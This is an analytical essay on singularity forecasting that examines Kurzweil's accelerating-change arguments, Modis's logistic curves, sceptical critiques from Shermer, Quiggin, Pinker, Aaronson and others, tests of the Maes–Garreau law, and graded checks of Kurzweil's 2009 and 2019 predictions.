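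Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody may extend a line on this kind of chart, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present has no room for the future. He said the chart's only purpose is to show that change has accelerated. In his response to Kelly, he agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere but said that its effects differ. Only a few thousand scientists cared, he said, when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000. When the network later grew by the same factor, from 10 million to 80 million, it changed the world.

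These replies let Kurzweil keep the 2045 date, because he calculated it from prices and a fixed threshold without using the chart. But he can then no longer use the chart as evidence of timing, despite its title. And if the effects depend on reaching a certain level, he needs a reason for choosing that level, and he has none for the factor of a billion.

Kurzweil's underlying claim is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He wrote that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the next fourteen years and then again in only seven. Some critics read these figures more literally than they need to. Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that continuing the series soon leads to absurdity. If the time halved at every step, growth would be hyperbolic and become infinite in 2028. With the rate doubling every decade, the third step takes about four and a half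 years instead of three and a half, the steps shrink more and more slowly, and the rate is always finite.

### The "knee" of the curve

Kurzweil says that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Modis answers that an exponential has no knee. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves whenever someone changes the height of the chart. For example, the curve of a quantity that doubles every year stays below a tenth of the chart's full height until late in year 7 on a ten-year chart, and until late in year 17 on a twenty-year chart.

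This is mathematically correct, and Kurzweil conceded as much to Kelly. He can still use "knee" to mean the time when a technology starts to change society. Modis considers that meaning too, but in his three examples, American oil production, Moore's law and world population, he places the knee at between 7% and 13% of the final ceiling. Growth after that point could multiply the quantity by 14 at most, far too little for a singularity.

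Kurzweil answers that a new logistic curve begins where the old one ends. Modis replies that the series itself follows a larger logistic curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil expects that computation won't reach its physical limits this century, so the two mainly disagree about how high the larger curve will rise before it levels off.

Fitting logistic curves is a poor way to predict when Kurzweil's exponential will bend, even if Modis is right that every exponential eventually does. His curve for world population since 1900 flattens out during this century, but his curve for the past 2,000 years reaches its ceiling around 2700, at 1.75 trillion people. Modis also put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of the population in the United States and not much above 67% in the European Union, and use in both has since risen well past those figures.

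### Who chose the milestones

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that the straight line on the chart could reflect the taste of whoever picked the events, so he combined fifteen lists from different sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined points form a thicker band, because the sources disagree about which events to include and when they happened, but the slope is the same.

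Modis, who supplied the data, is frank about its faults. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Another began as a class assignment that a biology professor posted on the internet. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

The more serious problem, which better lists would not remove, is that people remember recent events more clearly than distant ones. Modis grants that this alone could produce the whole pattern. An acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and Modis wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. Fifteen authors who all live in the present share this bias, so their agreement can't correct it.

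### Modis's logistic curve

Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) updates an analysis he first published in 2002. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that importance equals the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter wait means a larger change. He then fits an exponential and a logistic curve to the results and uses each to forecast the next five milestones.

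| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential version, milestones come much faster after 2021, reaching one every six days by 2022, and change becomes infinite within another year. Modis reports that none of the five expected milestones has appeared, nor has anything comparable to the internet, the discovery of DNA's structure or nuclear energy. He concludes that change reached its maximum in the 1990s and will now slow down.

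Kurzweil's own rule does no better than this exponential, which he could object he never endorsed. He says the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Modis's last two milestones fall in 1950 and 1995. If the rate of milestones also doubles every decade, and produced one milestone over those 45 years, it should have produced about five more by 2021.

A more promising defence is that nobody has a test for what counts as a milestone. Modis suggests that advances in AI, robotics and other fields could together count as the 29th, around 2033. Someone else could reasonably say that AI reached that point in the early 2020s. But that would still be only one milestone, and the exponential predicts five.

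The missing milestones therefore count against steady acceleration across all of history, but they are much weaker evidence for the logistic curve. The two curves fit the past about equally well and differ visibly only at the latest point. In 2012 Modis called the advantage of the logistic fit a weak argument. He also assumes the curve is symmetric and infers that the Universe has about 15 billion years left, which is a large conclusion to draw from 28 events. The missing milestones also have no bearing on the price of computing, which can keep falling even if historians identify no new ones.

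### The bet with Kapor

Unlike Good, Kurzweil has kept his dates. He still forecasts human-level AI by 2029 in the opening pages of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The wait has therefore shrunk from thirty years in 1999 to three in 2026.

Kurzweil has also bet money that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. His opponent is the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives Kapor's prediction as "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The wager was the first planned for the Long Now Foundation's programme of long-term bets, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains its rules. The stake is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

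The test is much harder than a short chat. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* reproduces the rules, under which three judges exchange typed messages with one computer and three people they don't know. Each judge questions each of the four for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a different version of the Turing test, but Kurzweil did not claim victory. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's version before 2030.

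If they are right, Kurzweil wins the bet and the 2005 version of his forecast comes true. His broader claim, that an AI will do everything any human can do, would still be undecided, because the judges see only text.

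## The argument that the singularity resembles failed visions of the future

Kurzweil's books made him famous enough to attract critics. Most compared his forecast with older visions of the future or with religious prophecy and expected it to fail as those had, giving little attention to his calculations. The main versions of this argument appeared between 2005 and 2008.

### Shermer on prophets and their lifetimes

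In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a July 2005 column in *Scientific American*, *Skeptic* magazine publisher Michael Shermer reviewed a longevity book co-written by Kurzweil. He said he was doubtful whenever people expected the "Big Thing" in their own lifetime. He wrote that evangelicals never expect the Second Coming in the generation after their own, and that secular doomsayers expect to be among the survivors. He also distrusted long extrapolations and thought human-like machine intelligence could be a century away.

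Fight Aging!'s *Knee-Jerk Skepticism* (2005) shared Shermer's doubts about Kurzweil's vitamin pills but objected that Shermer's timescales rested only on his own opinion. The objection is fair, and Shermer had said as much himself. By January 2012, a year after IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he had changed his estimate for human-level AI from perhaps a century away to "centuries away". In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, where he gave the new estimate, he joked that the singularity was ten years away and always would be. His main reason was that nobody understood how even a roundworm thinks, although researchers had mapped its whole nervous system.

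In *The Immortalist*, Shermer (2011) tried to justify the low odds with the Copernican principle, the presumption that nobody's own time or place is special. He gave no number, but a rough one follows from his 2005 column, which said that 100 billion people have ever lived. About eight billion are alive today, so a person picked at random from everyone born so far has about an 8% chance of being alive now. The share falls if many people are still to be born, but nobody knows by how much. The principle is only a reason to start with a low probability, since someone who applied it in 1940 would have got similarly low odds of living to see the first nuclear weapon.

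### Quiggin on cheap computing

The economist John Quiggin (2005) argued in more detail, in *Singularity draft review*, that change outside computing had become very slow. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a book would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and biotechnology had recently produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

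Quiggin did take Moore's law seriously. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. He argued that the effect on the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below one, spending on computing shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and the rest of the economy continues as usual. If it is above one, computing takes a growing share of spending, and more and more of the economy grows as fast as computing power. Quiggin called ordinary growth of about 3% a year a knife-edge case, because it requires an elasticity very close to one.

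The table shows what a thousandfold fall in price does to total spending on computation if the elasticity stays constant.

| Elasticity | Spending after a thousandfold fall in price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3% of the original |
| 0.9 | half |
| 1.0 | unchanged |
| 1.1 | double |
| 1.5 | about 32 times the original |

Quiggin thought the true value was a little above one. At 1.1, spending takes twenty years to double, so the edge is blunter than its name suggests. He also offered a reason why the value might stay near one. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so exponential progress in hardware yields only steady progress in results. (He called such problems "polynomial", and a reader pointed out that this was the wrong word.)

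Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out very rapid growth driven by computers. He wrote that even a small probability of such growth would be worth planning for.

### The 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity. In it, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely. His examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which were familiar ideas in his childhood but are not in use.

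In *If You Insist*, Pinker (2009) gave a second list of failed visions, which included meat grown in dishes, interactive television, the internet refrigerator and the paperless office. This time he explained the failures by arguing that a technology's effect on society depends on how billions of people judge its benefits and drawbacks, which nobody can predict. The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* had a humanlike computer and a mission to Jupiter, but its American women were secretaries, receptionists and flight attendants. It came out in 1968, when few people foresaw the feminism of the next decade.

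Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, denied in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that change was accelerating. He compared his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the first computers. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the arrival of the information age and the Pill. He had also watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it".

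Nordmann's comparison is a little unfair, because his grandmother's list covers about eighty years and his own covers fifty-two. He also chose both lists himself, as Kurzweil's critics say Kurzweil did with his milestones, and one reader replied with more than a hundred innovations since 1957. Even if Nordmann is right, his argument only counts against forecasts based on accelerating change. Good's intelligence explosion requires one machine that can design a better one, and that could happen even if technology had changed little in the preceding decades.

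Nordmann is more persuasive on extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and in 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. (A twentyfold gain every four years would have given more than a million bits a minute by then, and no user came near that.) Nordmann explained that the great concentration each bit took would hold the trend back, and that removing this burden would require knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. This kind of objection is more useful than a list of failures because it identifies the obstacle, and others can check whether it is still there.

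### Aaronson's five reasons and Hanson's reply

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, published the fullest statement of the sceptical view on his blog. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject:

1. Researchers cannot yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first. He compared the problem with P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Even the ablest people working on such a problem can't tell how far they are from the answer.
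2. The more distant a goal is, the likelier it becomes that people will discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. That nobody now has a decisive objection to uploading brains therefore counts for little.
3. There was not much worth saying about the singularity, and other people were already saying it well.
4. The Doomsday argument, which reasons from a person's own place among all the people who will ever live, made him less optimistic. If civilizations typically grow exponentially and then destroy themselves, most conscious beings live shortly before the end.
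5. He had worked in AI. At 12 he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, and got stuck only on the part that had to understand the question. Later he programmed football-playing robots and studied machine learning. He saw exciting progress, but he did not think a field must be either failing or about to reach its ultimate goal.

Forced to guess, Aaronson said human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that the singularity would come before 2045, or even before 2300.

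He conceded that the singularity broke no known law of physics and might happen if people survived long enough. He would gladly abolish death, and he thought machines that argued for their rights with originality and wit should get them. But he rejected the idea that superintelligent machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Beyond a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, only faster or slower, so people could follow such a machine's history in extreme slow motion.

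Aaronson's choice of career has no bearing on the singularity's date, and the Doomsday argument concerns whether civilization will last. The rest of his case supports uncertainty more than a long wait, since someone who can't tell how far away the singularity is can't know that it is centuries away. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment under the post, accusing Aaronson of mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was remote. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached by centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

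The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Aaronson on Singularity*, published on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that hand-coded AI was far off, that its arrival need not end poverty or despotism, and that most economists expected steady growth instead of Kurzweil's acceleration. But he was concerned about brain emulation, which he thought likely within about half a century. He argued that what people would prefer to happen first was irrelevant, because the danger was being "blind-sided" by what did happen. He thought the scenario deserved more attention than global warming. He also argued that further study could reduce the ignorance Aaronson described, but that academics avoided the subject because it seemed silly.

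Hanson's reply is a good answer to Aaronson's belief that enough people were already thinking about the subject, but it includes no calculation for the half-century, which runs to about 2058. Hanson may also have been right about hand-coded AI, but he gave no estimate for systems that learn from data, which have since changed many people's minds.

### The argument as premises

The critics share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

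1. The forecast of a singularity within a lifetime belongs to the class of bold visions of future technology.
2. Most of those visions failed.
3. Nothing known about this forecast sets it apart from the others.
4. This forecast will therefore probably fail too.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which critics seldom state. It also depends heavily on the critic's choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is.

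| Reference class | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites of mid-century futurism | domed cities, jet-pack commuting, nuclear cars | none arrived |
| Technologies that experts thought remote or impossible | aeroplanes, atomic energy | all arrived |
| Dated forecasts of human-level or superhuman machines, deadline past | Simon in 1960, Good in 1962 and 1965, Minsky in 1967 | none came true |
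| Extrapolations of computer hardware | Moore in 1965, Moravec in the late 1970s | came true |

The first two rows are nearly worthless as statistics because Pinker and Yudkowsky chose their examples for how they turned out. Pinker had no reason to list a vision that succeeded, nor Yudkowsky to mention perpetual motion, which experts correctly called impossible. Moore's forecast, in the last row, is hardly typical, since *Anticipating the singularity* (2008) called it probably the best technology prediction of all time.

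Among failed visions of the future, forecasts of thinking machines most closely resemble the singularity, and sceptics could add an older forecast. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction and later extended it to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Including his, five forecasts have passed their deadlines, and all five failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next forecast a one in seven chance of coming true, or about 14%.

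That figure is only rough, since two of the five forecasts are Good's and later forecasters had more information. A more serious problem is that until something happens for the first time, every forecast of it whose date has passed has been wrong, as was every promise of a powered aeroplane by some year before 1903.

A fairer sample is everything one person predicted at one time. In 1950 the science writer Waldemar Kaempffert described life fifty years ahead. He correctly foresaw interstate highways, automated factories, supercomputers that forecast the weather and machines much like modern medical scanners. He also expected family helicopters and 1,000-mile-an-hour rocket planes for the rich. His misses were in aviation, and three of these four hits depended on electronics. One man's list isn't proof, but it suggests that a forecast's accuracy depends more on its field than on how bold it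 sounds. A reader of Hanson's reply gave another example from outside transport, the Human Genome Project, which finished ahead of its forecast date.

### How much evidence could overcome a poor record

A poor record of past forecasts is a good reason to start with a low probability, but later evidence should still change it. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. An observation three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. A second, independent observation of the same strength makes them even. A sceptic who starts at 1% needs evidence 99 times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong to reach even odds, which is demanding but possible. No evidence can move someone who starts at zero, and the failure of earlier forecasts, such as domed cities, can't justify starting there. Taken literally, Shermer's joke that the singularity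 will always be ten years away implies a probability of zero.

Evidence for the singularity has to be of a kind that the failed visions lacked. Performance that keeps improving while the cost falls is much better evidence than a working prototype, which is not enough on its own. A rocket belt carried a man through the air in 1961, but it never improved in that way, and people still don't commute by rocket belt.

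### Visions that cost too much and visions that came late

Most of the famous failed visions were physically possible. Engineers could roof a small city, and airlines flew supersonic passengers for decades, but too few people would pay what either cost. *The Next Big Thing?*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times review of Kurzweil, noted that people went from Kitty Hawk to the moon within one lifetime, and that an earlier futurist might have concluded that by 2000 everyone would be flying to Europe in their own plane.

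This objection is weak against human-level AI, which would do work that employers already pay people to do and so would have a market as soon as it cost less than their wages. The objection is stronger against the merger with machines that Kurzweil expects by 2045, because people would have to want it. The same review predicted that some would refuse for aesthetic or religious reasons, and Pinker's point about billions of private judgments also applies.

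Other visions came true later than predicted. Diners in Singapore have been able to order meat grown from cells since 2020, and shops sell internet-connected refrigerators, so Pinker's second list is shorter than it was in 2009. Simon and Newell's chess champion also arrived late, after forty years instead of ten.

Whether human-level AI arrives within a lifetime then depends on how late it is. If Kurzweil's forecast also runs thirty years late, human-level AI comes in 2059, when a person aged 30 in 2026 is 63. But the chess forecast also took four times as long as promised. Four times the 24 years that Kurzweil allowed in 2005 gives 2101, when the same person would be 105. The chess case fits both corrections equally well, but most of today's adults would live to see human-level AI only under the first.

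### The comparison with religious prophecy

The journalist John Horgan wrote in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* that he would love to believe in the singularity but considered it a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Horgan and others called it a rapture for nerds or geeks. First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008) quotes a passage from *Spectrum* that accuses forecasters of choosing "a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". The Maes–Garreau law, which holds that forecasters as a group do this, can be tested with data, but the same accusation against one person is a claim about his motive.

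A motive does not make a forecast false, but it can be a reason to trust the forecaster less. If Kurzweil would have predicted a date within his lifetime whatever the evidence, his prediction is not evidence that the singularity will happen by then. His hopes do not affect the price of computing, so the objection does not weaken that part of his case. It matters most where he relied on judgment, as in his date for the software and his choice of a billionfold as the threshold for 2045.

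Horgan uses the comparison better in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* to answer the suggestion that the singularity deserves respect because clever, successful people believe in it. He writes that he knows clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

The two sides also can't be cleanly distinguished by their motives. Aaronson wrote that emotions and experiences coloured his own view as much as Kurzweil's. Shermer's claim that prophets always count themselves among the chosen few no longer holds either. In May 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, which would spare no one, including them.

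### Sceptics since 2008

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had a motive for doubting the singularity. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes him as preferring a world in which computers are "still very very stupid". He also thought that human life would end if Kurzweil's ideas came true. In 2023, after seeing what large language models could do, he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse people soon. Aaronson took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, which released ChatGPT later that year. Few people would make such a move for a technology they still thought was centuries or millennia away, though the job did not commit him to a new date.

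Two changes of mind are too few to show a general shift in opinion, but Hofstadter's deserves some weight because he had dreaded the conclusion for years and came to it anyway. These changes also show that his earlier confidence and Aaronson's guess of millennia were poor guides to the date.

Quiggin has changed much less. He republished his review after seven years in *Singularity review repost* (Quiggin, 2012) and saw little need to alter it. He published it again on 19 October 2026, after finding it with the help of AI; he had forgotten writing it. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) says that Kurzweil's book anticipated nearly all the claims people now make about AI, and recommends the passage on elasticity to anyone following the debate about AI and economic growth.

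In his subtitle, Quiggin writes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke about fusion is that the wait never gets shorter. That was true of Good's forecasts but not of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's date of 2045 was forty years away when Quiggin first reviewed the book. In 2026 it is nineteen years away, close to the twenty in Quiggin's subtitle.

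## Whether forecasters favour their own lifetime, and how their predictions scored

If forecasters choose a date for the singularity to suit their own lifespan, comparing their predictions with their ages should reveal it. This comparison is usually possible because most birth dates are public. Many forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions, and several groups have checked how many came true.

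### The Maes–Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by moving their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such uploading and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, wrote in *Flesh and Machines* that the years matched for every one of them. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

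Kevin Kelly made a similar comparison in 2007, using predicted dates for the singularity instead of uploading. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* he reported that half the predictions put the singularity within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed similar hopes about other technologies, so Kelly named a law after Maes and Garreau: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point." The point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive.

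Kelly's own chart barely supports his law that most predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Only half of them do, even with a generous assumed lifespan of 100. His law is also weaker than Maes's claim. She found dates bunched at the end of life, whereas a 25-year-old who expects the singularity in ten years fits Kelly's law without any sign of hoping for a last-minute rescue. Kelly also suggested a more innocent cause, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so place whatever they can imagine before it.

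### Armstrong and Sotala's test

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stronger claim on a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

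- for a range, he took the midpoint
- for a 50% chance by some year, he took that year
- for a survey, he took the median respondent's answer
- for a date that referred to partial AI or superintelligence, he used it unchanged if the forecaster gave no other.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. For each one, they subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so zero means that AI was predicted for the year the forecaster was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of zero.

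I. J. Good's forecasts illustrate the test. He was born in December 1916. Kaj Sotala assumed a life expectancy of 80 in an early version of the test, which puts Good's expected death in 1996.

| Forecast made in | Good's age | Predicted year | Years after 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 42 | 1979 | −17 |
| 1962 | 45 | 1978 | −18 |
| 1965 | 48 | 2000 | +4 |
| 1970 | 53 | 1994 | −2 |

Good's forecasts of 1965 and 1970 count as matches, but the other two do not. If he had always predicted that AI would arrive at the end of his expected lifespan, his predicted wait would have fallen with each forecast, from 37 years in 1959 to 26 in 1970. The waits he predicted were 20, 16, 35 and 24 years. He lived to 92, so all four dates fell within his lifetime and satisfy Kelly's law.

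The result also depends on how one interprets the forecast. In *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post about the same data, Armstrong says he had to decide whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or an end date. If Good's 1965 forecast is a range, its midpoint is 1982 and the match disappears.

Kurzweil fits the stronger claim better than Good does. He was born in February 1948 and will turn 80 in 2028, a year before his date for human-level AI. He is so well known that his example makes the pattern easy to believe. His date for the singularity itself fits less well, because he would be 97 by then.

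Sotala posted individual results for 37 people, with one forecast each, under the blog post. They are less clear-cut than the 22% suggests. The median forecast was for AI to arrive two years after the forecaster's death. Nine people expected it in the last ten years of their lives, three in the decade before that, and five in the decade after their deaths. This cluster of nine is the only sign of Maes's pattern, and it could easily be chance. It could also arise without any fear of death, since a 60-year-old who simply thinks AI is twenty years away would fit the pattern.

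Sotala's data also did not support Kelly's weaker claim, that forecasters tend to place the event within their own lifetime. He counted 46 people's earliest forecasts and found that 19 fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 27 did not. The figure of 27 is slightly too high because he included people of unknown age only if their forecast date was so late that they would obviously be dead by then. Even so, about half of all forecasters expected to die before the event.

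The forecasters' ages provide a better test. If everyone expected AI to arrive around the time of their own death, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017 for the 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. A few forecasts of several centuries could hide a faint pattern, but probably not one as strong as Maes described.

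Maes may still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading could directly save a person from death, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. A wish to survive should therefore distort predicted dates for uploading much more than those for AI. Maes studied predictions about uploading, and Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions about AI, so their findings are compatible. If this explanation is right, the lifetime bias gives little reason to distrust a predicted date for human-level AI.

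### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala instead found that 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed clustered similarly. One common explanation is that a forecast of about twenty years makes the forecaster's work seem relevant and can't be proved wrong before the forecaster retires.

If forecasts made years apart all predict the same wait, that is a bad sign whatever the forecasters' motives. For example, if forecasters in 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990 all say "in twenty years", they are predicting 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and at most one of those dates can be right. If forecasters could tell how much work remained, the predicted wait would shrink as that work got done.

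An honest forecaster could still give the same answer every year. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always give even odds that it comes within twenty years. But this forecaster is admitting that past research is no guide to how close AI is. At 3.4% a year, the chance of going sixty years without AI is only one in eight, so after sixty such years the forecaster should suspect that the figure is too high.

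The cluster may also reflect who publishes a date. Suppose that in every decade, people's estimates of how far away AI is are spread evenly between 1 and 100 years, but only those who expect it in 10 to 30 years write about it. The published forecasts will then average 20 years in every decade, while the average estimate stays at about 50. People who think AI is impossible give no date, so they never appear on the chart.

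AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave later dates, while the rest roughly agreed. It estimated the typical difference at about a decade. AI researchers in one set of interviews gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 in public statements.

Armstrong's data also leaves out long forecasts, because he recorded only the median answer of each survey. In the 1972 survey, 42% of the computer scientists expected to wait more than fifty years, yet Armstrong noted that no prediction before the 1990s had a wait that long.

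The cluster is therefore weak evidence of what researchers as a whole believed, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. It is a better reason to give little weight to any single public claim that AI is twenty years away, since people have made the same claim before and been wrong.

### Whether experts differ from everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI. People get better at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. Experts are also better at predicting the results of steady work, such as improving computer chips, than at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. When Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert predictions with 33 by non-experts, they found almost no difference in how far off the two groups thought human-level AI was.

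That comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. One possible entry in the column was "expert authority", but this described how a prediction was justified, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by occupation. In the table, AGI researchers are people who work directly towards artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

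| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts found similar differences in its cleaned data. Among forecasts made from 2000 onwards, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. It was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but each of those two groups had only six members.

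Forecasts differ by occupation, but these figures can't show who is right. AGI researchers may know something that others do not, or people who already expect AI soon may be more likely to become AGI researchers.

AI Impacts also disagrees in part with the claim that recent forecasts look just like the failed ones. Forecasts from before and after 2000 predicted similar waits overall, but the six made before 1980 all predicted waits shorter than the median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. The earliest forecasters were probably more optimistic than their successors, although six forecasts is a small sample.

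### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail, so his predictions are unusually easy to check. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, reports the score Kurzweil gave himself. Of 108 predictions for 2009, he judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. His better-known figure of 86% comes from a longer list of 147 predictions, of which he judged 115 correct and 12 essentially correct. Without those 12, the score is 78%.

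Armstrong organized an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who marked each one true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Their instructions were to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and not to penalize him for stating the obvious, but also not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. They judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, was harsher, judging 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

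Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with 10% undecided. The graders rated the prediction that an underclass would still exist as the most accurate. All of them rejected several predictions about virtual reality, including one that three-dimensional phone calls would be so convincing that people couldn't tell whether somebody was really in the room.

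Some of the fall from 42% to 24% may come from stricter rules. The instructions for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required a statement to be true in 2019 itself, so Kurzweil no longer had two extra years. But that is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since more than half the statements were plainly false rather than close to true.

### One prediction, two verdicts

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network. Rennie doubted that many people carried a dozen, even counting phones, music players and bank cards with chips. He also doubted that more than a phone and its earpiece were connected.

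Kurzweil, unlike Rennie, counted each processor core as a separate computer. In a defence that a reader quotes under *Assessing Kurzweil*, he says that by this count people would soon have more than a dozen computers and arguably already did. A person with an eight-core laptop and a four-core phone would have twelve, whereas Rennie would count two.

Rennie's reading is better, because hardly anyone in 1999 would have understood "a dozen computers" to mean two devices. Armstrong asked graders to read each statement as someone would have read it then, which rules out Kurzweil's defence.

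Rennie had the same complaint about Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010. The claim was false if it meant that computers would be too small to see, and already true if it meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers. Many in the 2005 audience probably had such devices in their pockets.

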